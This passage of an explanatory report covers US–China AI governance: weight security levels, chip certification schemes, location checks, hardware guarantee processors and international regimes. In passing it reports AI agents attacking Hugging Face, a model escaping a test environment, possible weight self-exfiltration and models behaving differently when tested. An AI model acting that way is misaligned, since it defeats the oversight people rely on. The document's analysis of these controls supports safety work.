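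According to Bucknall and colleagues, citing a history by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the United States shared the basic designs of its weapon locks with the Soviet Union. Both governments could see the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962.

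The United States kept the codes and the detailed engineering to itself. Secrecy mattered more as the locks grew more sophisticated, because designers built later versions deep into the warhead, and explaining the lock would have meant explaining part of the bomb. After 2001, American officials considered giving such locks to Pakistan but decided against it, citing legal restrictions, The New York Times reported in 2007. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch". Pakistan instead accepted less sensitive help, including equipment for detecting nuclear material.

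The precedent shows that rivals can share a safety technology while competing over the weapon it protects. But the lock did not make the bomb more powerful, whereas alignment affects everything a model does and makes it a more dependable tool for whoever holds it. American engineers also knew that their locks worked. Nobody yet has a method that reliably aligns a superhuman system, so states could share only research that might help. And the American government controlled the lock designs in 1962, while private companies today hold most of the unpublished work on alignment and would have to agree to share it.

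The closest equivalent to the lock in AI is security for a model's weights, because both keep unauthorized people from using something dangerous. The United States would benefit if Chinese laboratories kept their best models safe from terrorists. But good security would also keep out American spies, which may be one reason for Washington to hesitate.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

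The American and Chinese presidents first put AI on the agenda of a summit in 2023. Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Contact resumed under President Trump. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi accepted the alert channel in Washington a few days later, and the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"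 would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Trump's enthusiasm had limits. Just after the summit he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). By November his administration sounded more open to cooperation. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said on 20 November that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Bessent added that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

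The alert channel is the most concrete result, but it is still vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to use it, since warning that a model has escaped would reveal a failure and some of the model's capabilities. Officials can pass on only what developers tell them. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues for direct channels between companies and between researchers, who would usually know first.

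### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi posted an unusually alarmed essay online. In "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", an author signing as Qing Yuan (青原, 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. Qing adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

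Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In July the journal's website had already published 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the Hugging Face attack that treated loss of control as a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach for giving safety too little attention. On 27 November the website reissued the part of the essay that contains the warning, as 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

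Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slower development. Its practical proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing wants countries to develop and openly share tools for spotting risks, tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes. To build trust, Qing suggests they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic diplomacy, but working together on flood warnings would not help countries learn how to keep control of a frontier model.

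### Have chip controls got in the way?

Qing argues that "individual countries" have worn down trust between the great powers by repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. In Qing's view, this has made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. China wants the controls lifted, so a party journal has an obvious motive for blaming them. The claim is still plausible, and the law gives it some support. Designs for advanced chips are controlled technology, so American and Chinese engineers could not freely work together on checks built into those chips, even though verification is one of the safer areas in the 2025 study.

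Official meetings, however, have continued despite the chip controls. The Geneva dialogue took place 19 months after the October 2022 controls began. In November 2026 the United States tightened the controls just as Trump set off to meet Xi, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports. Beijing condemned the new rule and promised any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), but the presidents still met and talked about guardrails afterwards. China does sometimes break off safety talks as a punishment. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but it did not do the same over chips.

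Still, holding a meeting is much easier than sharing research. Both accounts may be right, because an alert line and an exchange of testing practices require far less trust than the joint risk assessment that Qing says has stalled. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, but their figures on collaboration can't settle the matter. They leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they cover almost none of the period since the controls began.

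Growing alarm about the models is a simpler explanation for the contact between the United States and China than the controls are. By the September summit, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment. The controls could also have encouraged contact, because they add to the suspicion between the two countries and Bessent said that the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Former American officials told Chow that safety talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is more valuable when the two industries are becoming more separate. But China has an interest in withholding that insight, and no official seems to have said that the controls led Beijing to agree to talks.

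Trump attributed his reluctance to the American lead. If chip controls lengthen that lead, they may discourage sharing more by persuading Washington that it has nothing to gain than by offending Beijing. That conclusion would be a mistake unless American enmity is extreme, because a rival's accident can still harm the country that is ahead.

Much useful sharing needs no negotiation, because American export rules generally do not cover published research and China's draft controls would also exempt it. After METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack in August, any Chinese developer could check its own agents for the same behaviour without an Nvidia chip or an American model.

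## Can the same measures serve both aims?

Export controls keep chips from rivals, and honesty tests check how a model behaves, but each serves only one of the two aims. A measure that served both would be more useful than either. Three candidates come up repeatedly: better security for model weights, access to chips in exchange for following safety rules, and monitoring devices built into the chips.

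### Securing the weights

To steal a model, a thief has to copy a very large file out of a guarded computer system without anyone noticing. A misaligned model that tried to escape its developer's control by copying itself elsewhere would have to do this too, so the same defences work against both.

One such defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries at most 1 megabit a second, copying them out would take about 185 days, whether a spy or the model was doing it. Compressing them to a quarter of that size would cut the time to 46 days, which would still give security staff time to notice. A busy commercial service needs a faster connection to send its answers, so the limit has to be looser or apply to each machine separately.

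This kind of security is usually measured against *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. It lists 38 methods of attack, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each. It then describes five security levels.

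| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Most of those hackers' top-priority operations |

In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached SL3. By the spring of 2026 the leading developers had roughly reached that level, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on their security. This is one commentator's judgement rather than an audit finding, but if it is right, a determined state could probably still steal a frontier model.

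The same commentary lists several lapses at Anthropic that took much less skill to exploit. In March 2026 a misconfigured website system revealed the existence of its Mythos model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool. The outsiders who reached Mythos itself in April used a contractor's access. None of these incidents involved stolen weights.

SL3 covers insiders, but RAND mainly had people in mind. A model that writes its developer's training code may have more access than most employees, and hundreds of copies can work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. A company that can stop a disloyal engineer might still fail to stop its own models, as OpenAI did before its September pause.

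*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should first protect the riskiest models they use internally. These include versions without refusal training, which testers use to measure dangerous abilities, and models that researchers have trained to deceive. Such models would be especially useful to a criminal and especially dangerous if they escaped human control, so both aims favor protecting them first. The commentary proposes a minimum of roughly SL4 for them.

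Reaching SL5 would take longer, because it depends partly on purpose-built facilities and hardware that companies have to plan years ahead. It could also slow researchers down. A company has little reason to accept that slowdown if its competitors do not, which is an argument for a common rule. RAND has since outlined four ways to organise one: standards that a government enforces, government approval of developers that want federal business, certification by an industry group, and self-regulation with more official help.

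Even excellent weight security leaves many risks unaddressed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage over the internet without copying their weights anywhere. Securing one company's weights also does not restrict models that others have published. And a rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer made them. RAND points out in a separate report that such insights can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so they are harder to protect than a file on a server.

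### Certifying countries

Under the second approach, countries would get access to chips and markets only if they regulated AI properly. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of individual companies or models.

The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits whether each country can enforce them. It cannot ground an airline itself, but the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. No government wants its national carrier barred, so governments have a reason to pass the audits.

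For AI, states would agree on minimum standards and write them into their own laws. The organization would then check each state's law and its ability to enforce it. Certified states would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries at any stage of production, and they could refuse to export chips to those countries.

International agreements often fail because punishing a violator is a burden that every member would rather leave to someone else. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member would have to shut out uncertified countries to keep its own access. This would make enforcement the default, though the scheme could collapse if one very large market left.

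National regulators would deal with the companies, so a frontier developer would not have to open its files to inspectors from rival states. Countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies. However, the proposal excludes military and intelligence systems, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

### What would a state have to prove to get chips?

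Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to be following its safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly lets its members export nuclear material only under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Suppose the United Arab Emirates wanted to buy 50,000 such chips. Under a combination of the two proposals, it would have to show that:

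- Companies tell its regulator about every very large training run in advance, including the hardware they will use and the risks they expect.
- Only companies that can protect their weights, and have followed the rules in the past, may train such models.
- Large data centres account for every advanced chip they buy, refuse to serve unlicensed projects and report frontier training.
- The regulator has the staff and legal powers to catch and punish violations.

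Belfield would build up to this in four phases. First, chip makers and sellers would give each advanced chip an identity number and enter every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. The second phase would add random audits and a record of who was responsible for each chip, so the last recorded holder would have to answer for a missing one. In the third, manufacturers would add security features to the chips. Members would refuse chips to states outside the scheme only in the last phase.

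A state that broke the rules after delivery would keep its chips, but they would soon be out of date. Belfield sees this as a strength of the agreement, since anyone who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. The threat of losing access to new chips is weaker against a state that only wants to run a stolen or downloaded model, because older chips can do that.

The plan could also increase smuggling and give excluded countries more reason to make their own chips. Belfield acknowledges that it might look like an unfair club, and expects the agency to consist mainly of American allies, without China. China's absence would be a large gap, since it has the main frontier developers outside the United States. Belfield argued in 2024 that existing controls already denied China advanced chips, and that the agreement would at least offer it a way to earn them. The United States has since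 allowed some sales to China, but its conditions cover things like American supply and who the users are, not whether the buyer tests its models for deception.

Access agreements can therefore serve both aims only if the safety rules are good. A government could prove that its regulator is competent and that its companies guard their model weights and ran the required tests, but not that the models are aligned, because no accepted test shows that.

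### Checking where a chip is

An agreement of this kind would be easier to enforce if the chips could report on themselves. The simplest mechanism checks a chip's location in three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

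No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the signal is sent, the round trip is at most 600 kilometres, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not pass as one in Singapore, because the round trip from Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds.

A slow reply is less informative because a busy network may have caused the delay. The check also depends on how well the chip protects its secret key. Someone who extracted the key could ship the chip to Shanghai and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the questions.

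The check also does not show who is using the chip. A processor in Malaysia would pass every time, even if a Chinese company were renting it, so location checks help against smuggling but not against remote access.

### A second chip to watch the first

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a more ambitious mechanism. It would work as follows:

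1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, inside a casing that disables the device if anyone tampers with it.
2. The guarantee processor records what the AI chip does, such as how many operations it performs.
3. It signs statements about that record, which an inspector can check without having to trust the chip's owner.
4. In a stronger version, it also enforces rules. It could block a forbidden training run, or stop the chip when its operating licence expires.

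"Flexible" means the parties can update the rules as the technology changes. For example, two governments could agree that neither would train a model above a certain size without the other's consent.

Each side would first have to trust the device. Many people have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, so China might reasonably refuse an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the device together and justifying every choice, or using two guarantee processors, one from each side, whose outputs have to match. Each side might also build its own casing for the device, with one casing inside the other.

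Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examined a random 1 in 1,000 and someone had compromised 1,000 of the devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

The chance of detection would be 95 per cent with 3,000 compromised devices but only 0.1 per cent with one. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large secret training project, which needs thousands of chips, than at preventing a theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to get a powerful model out of the system.

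They also accept that criminals could still find small amounts of unmonitored computing power. The mechanism targets the most powerful models, so it does little to prevent misuse of models that run on a few ordinary chips.

### What can a chip prove about a model?

| Question | What a chip mechanism could show |
|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | That it is within some distance of a trusted server |
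| How much computing has it done? | A signed count, if nobody has tampered with the device |
| Is it training a model or running one? | Possibly an answer, but the methods are still immature |
| Did the developer run an agreed test? | Potentially a signed record of the test, the model and the result |
| Is the model aligned? | Nothing directly |

A signed record could prove that a model passed a test for deception, but a model that recognised the test might behave differently afterwards. A count of the operations used in training is even less useful for detecting deception, because training an honest model and a deceptive one can take exactly the same amount of computing.

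The mechanisms could still help with alignment indirectly. They might confirm that the model in use is the one that assessors examined, or that a rival has paused. A developer that could see its rivals pausing would have less reason to cut corners on safety. Letting the licence on a set of chips expire could also stop a misaligned model from running on them, though whoever issues the licences could use the same power to disable chips that another country's hospitals rely on. Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American locks for their nuclear weapons.

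Chip monitoring also misses much of the research that makes AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers made about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Researchers do need far more chips to check which ideas work at full scale, so chip monitoring would catch some of this work later.

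Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. Many depend on people, such as stationing auditors inside companies, interviewing researchers and rewarding whistleblowers. The US financial regulator already gives informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

### Four international regimes

These tools could support very different arrangements between states. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager think that only four of these arrangements could govern AI in states' military sectors (*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, 2024).

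| Regime | How it works | Risks it reaches | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonproliferation with norms of use** | A few powers keep the technology, agree how to use it and share some benefits | Misuse by terrorists and smaller states, and accidents among developers it excludes | Accidents and races inside the club |
| **Intrusive verification** | States or an international agency monitor AI development everywhere and enforce limits | Dangerous development and races, even among the major powers | Secret projects that inspectors miss |
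| **International monopoly** | One international body controls the most advanced AI | Races between states and the carelessness they cause | The body's own accidents, and its capture by one group of states |
| **Hegemony** | One state or company gets too far ahead for others to catch | Races, once the lead is secure | Abuse and accidents by the winner, and the struggle to become the winner |

Emery-Xu and colleagues say little about hegemony beyond warning of its ethical dangers, so its row partly extends their reasoning about the other regimes.

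They consider nonproliferation the most feasible, because it has worked before and suits the states that already have the technology. It would require the least of the major powers, who would not have to open their own laboratories to inspection. Without such inspections, it would not stop one of those laboratories from building a misaligned system.

They suggest that nonproliferation would be enough if the danger levelled off. If researchers learned how to align one broad class of AI systems, the major powers would have little reason to build riskier ones for a small gain in capability. Keeping the technology from everyone else might then deal with most of the remaining danger. But if the riskier systems were always much more powerful, the major powers would keep taking the risk of building them. The case for nonproliferation as a lasting solution therefore depends on progress in alignment.

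Intrusive verification would address more of the risk, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons is not a clear case because the major powers already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful to them. The treaty also had no effective inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, when the technology barely worked, and withdrew once it began to look practical.

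An international monopoly has an even less encouraging history. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, proposed that an international body control nuclear technology, including uranium mines. It argued that inspections alone could not provide security while nations remained rivals. The plan failed. A monopoly might suit AI better if the leader's advantage keeps growing, since the international body could then stay ahead without inspecting everyone. But a state that captured the body would have enormous power.

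Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to choose a regime. Tracking advanced chips would help with several of them, so governments could start on that before they agree on which one to adopt.

### Is nuclear policy the wrong model?

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear policy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two specialists in military technology, think this is a mistake. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they give three reasons:

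- AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology has few uses and its most important one is a weapon.
- A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can withhold. AI has no equivalent, because people can copy software, smuggle chips and find ways to need fewer of them.
- Having even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

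They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. They think export controls can delay a technology's spread but not stop it.

Belfield had already made the opposing case on the second point. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip have between one and three. By that measure, advanced AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. They also make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Horowitz and Kahn reply, in effect, that this concentration is temporary and that smugglers already get around it.

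Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed capabilities suggests that both are partly right. The comparison with uranium works fairly well for the chips that train a frontier model, but badly for a finished model or for last year's capabilities. Belfield concedes that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if developers stopped needing ever more computing power to make progress.

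Horowitz and Kahn's third point would not hold if a superintelligence gave its owner a permanent lead. They accept that this is possible but consider the idea vague and unproven. Someone who expects such a system within a few years will find the nuclear comparison more persuasive than someone who expects AI to improve steadily.

In practice, the gap is smaller than their title suggests. They would rather rely on standards bodies, and one they cite as a good example, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is also a model for the International AI Organization. They would probably still object to cutting uncertified countries off from chips. But a certification scheme can begin with common standards and either add the trade restrictions later or leave them out.

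### Could governments lose the means to verify restraint?

Waiting to see who is right may be risky. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may one day want to stop dangerous AI development and find that they no longer can. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the paper's argument, governments need to keep the option of a halt but do not need to halt development now.

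Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, which inspectors could find, but running it may take only a few. So an agreement has to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Deleting the model afterwards would not reassure a rival, because training creates many copies on different machines and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone.

The computing power needed for a given ability also keeps falling, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year in the estimates Barnett cites. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, the same ability would take ten chips in about eight years at the slower rate, or in a little over two at the faster one. By then no inspector could realistically find everyone able to train such a model.

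Barnett considers some of these changes almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. Chips that have spread to thousands of unrecorded owners would be difficult to track down. Political obstacles, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, are easier to reverse.

Barnett wants governments to record where advanced chips are, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Monitoring devices would also have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, and the US and Chinese governments would start to exchange information. These steps would serve both aims, since a government that knows where the chips are can use that knowledge to act against smugglers now and to verify a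 pause later.

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody knows when it will be too late. The same uncertainty means that it may already be too late. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it substantially helps to develop a catastrophic successor, and the models that are speeding up research at Anthropic may already fit that definition. If they do, the training of some dangerous models can no longer be prevented. Chip tracking would still limit how many copies of them people could run, but that is much harder than preventing their training.

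To explain why major powers would accept inspections they have usually refused, Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Emery-Xu and colleagues read those treaties less hopefully, because by then both countries had enough warheads to survive an attack and strike back, so extra ones were worth little. A more capable AI system may still be worth a great deal to the country that builds it.

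They also think verified limits are easiest to agree on before one country gets far ahead, because a leader has more to give up. Controls on chip-making equipment help preserve the concentrated supply chain that any future inspectors would need. But if the controls also lengthen the American lead, Washington may see less reason to admit those inspectors. And if they push China into building a separate supply chain, the inspectors will have more factories to watch.
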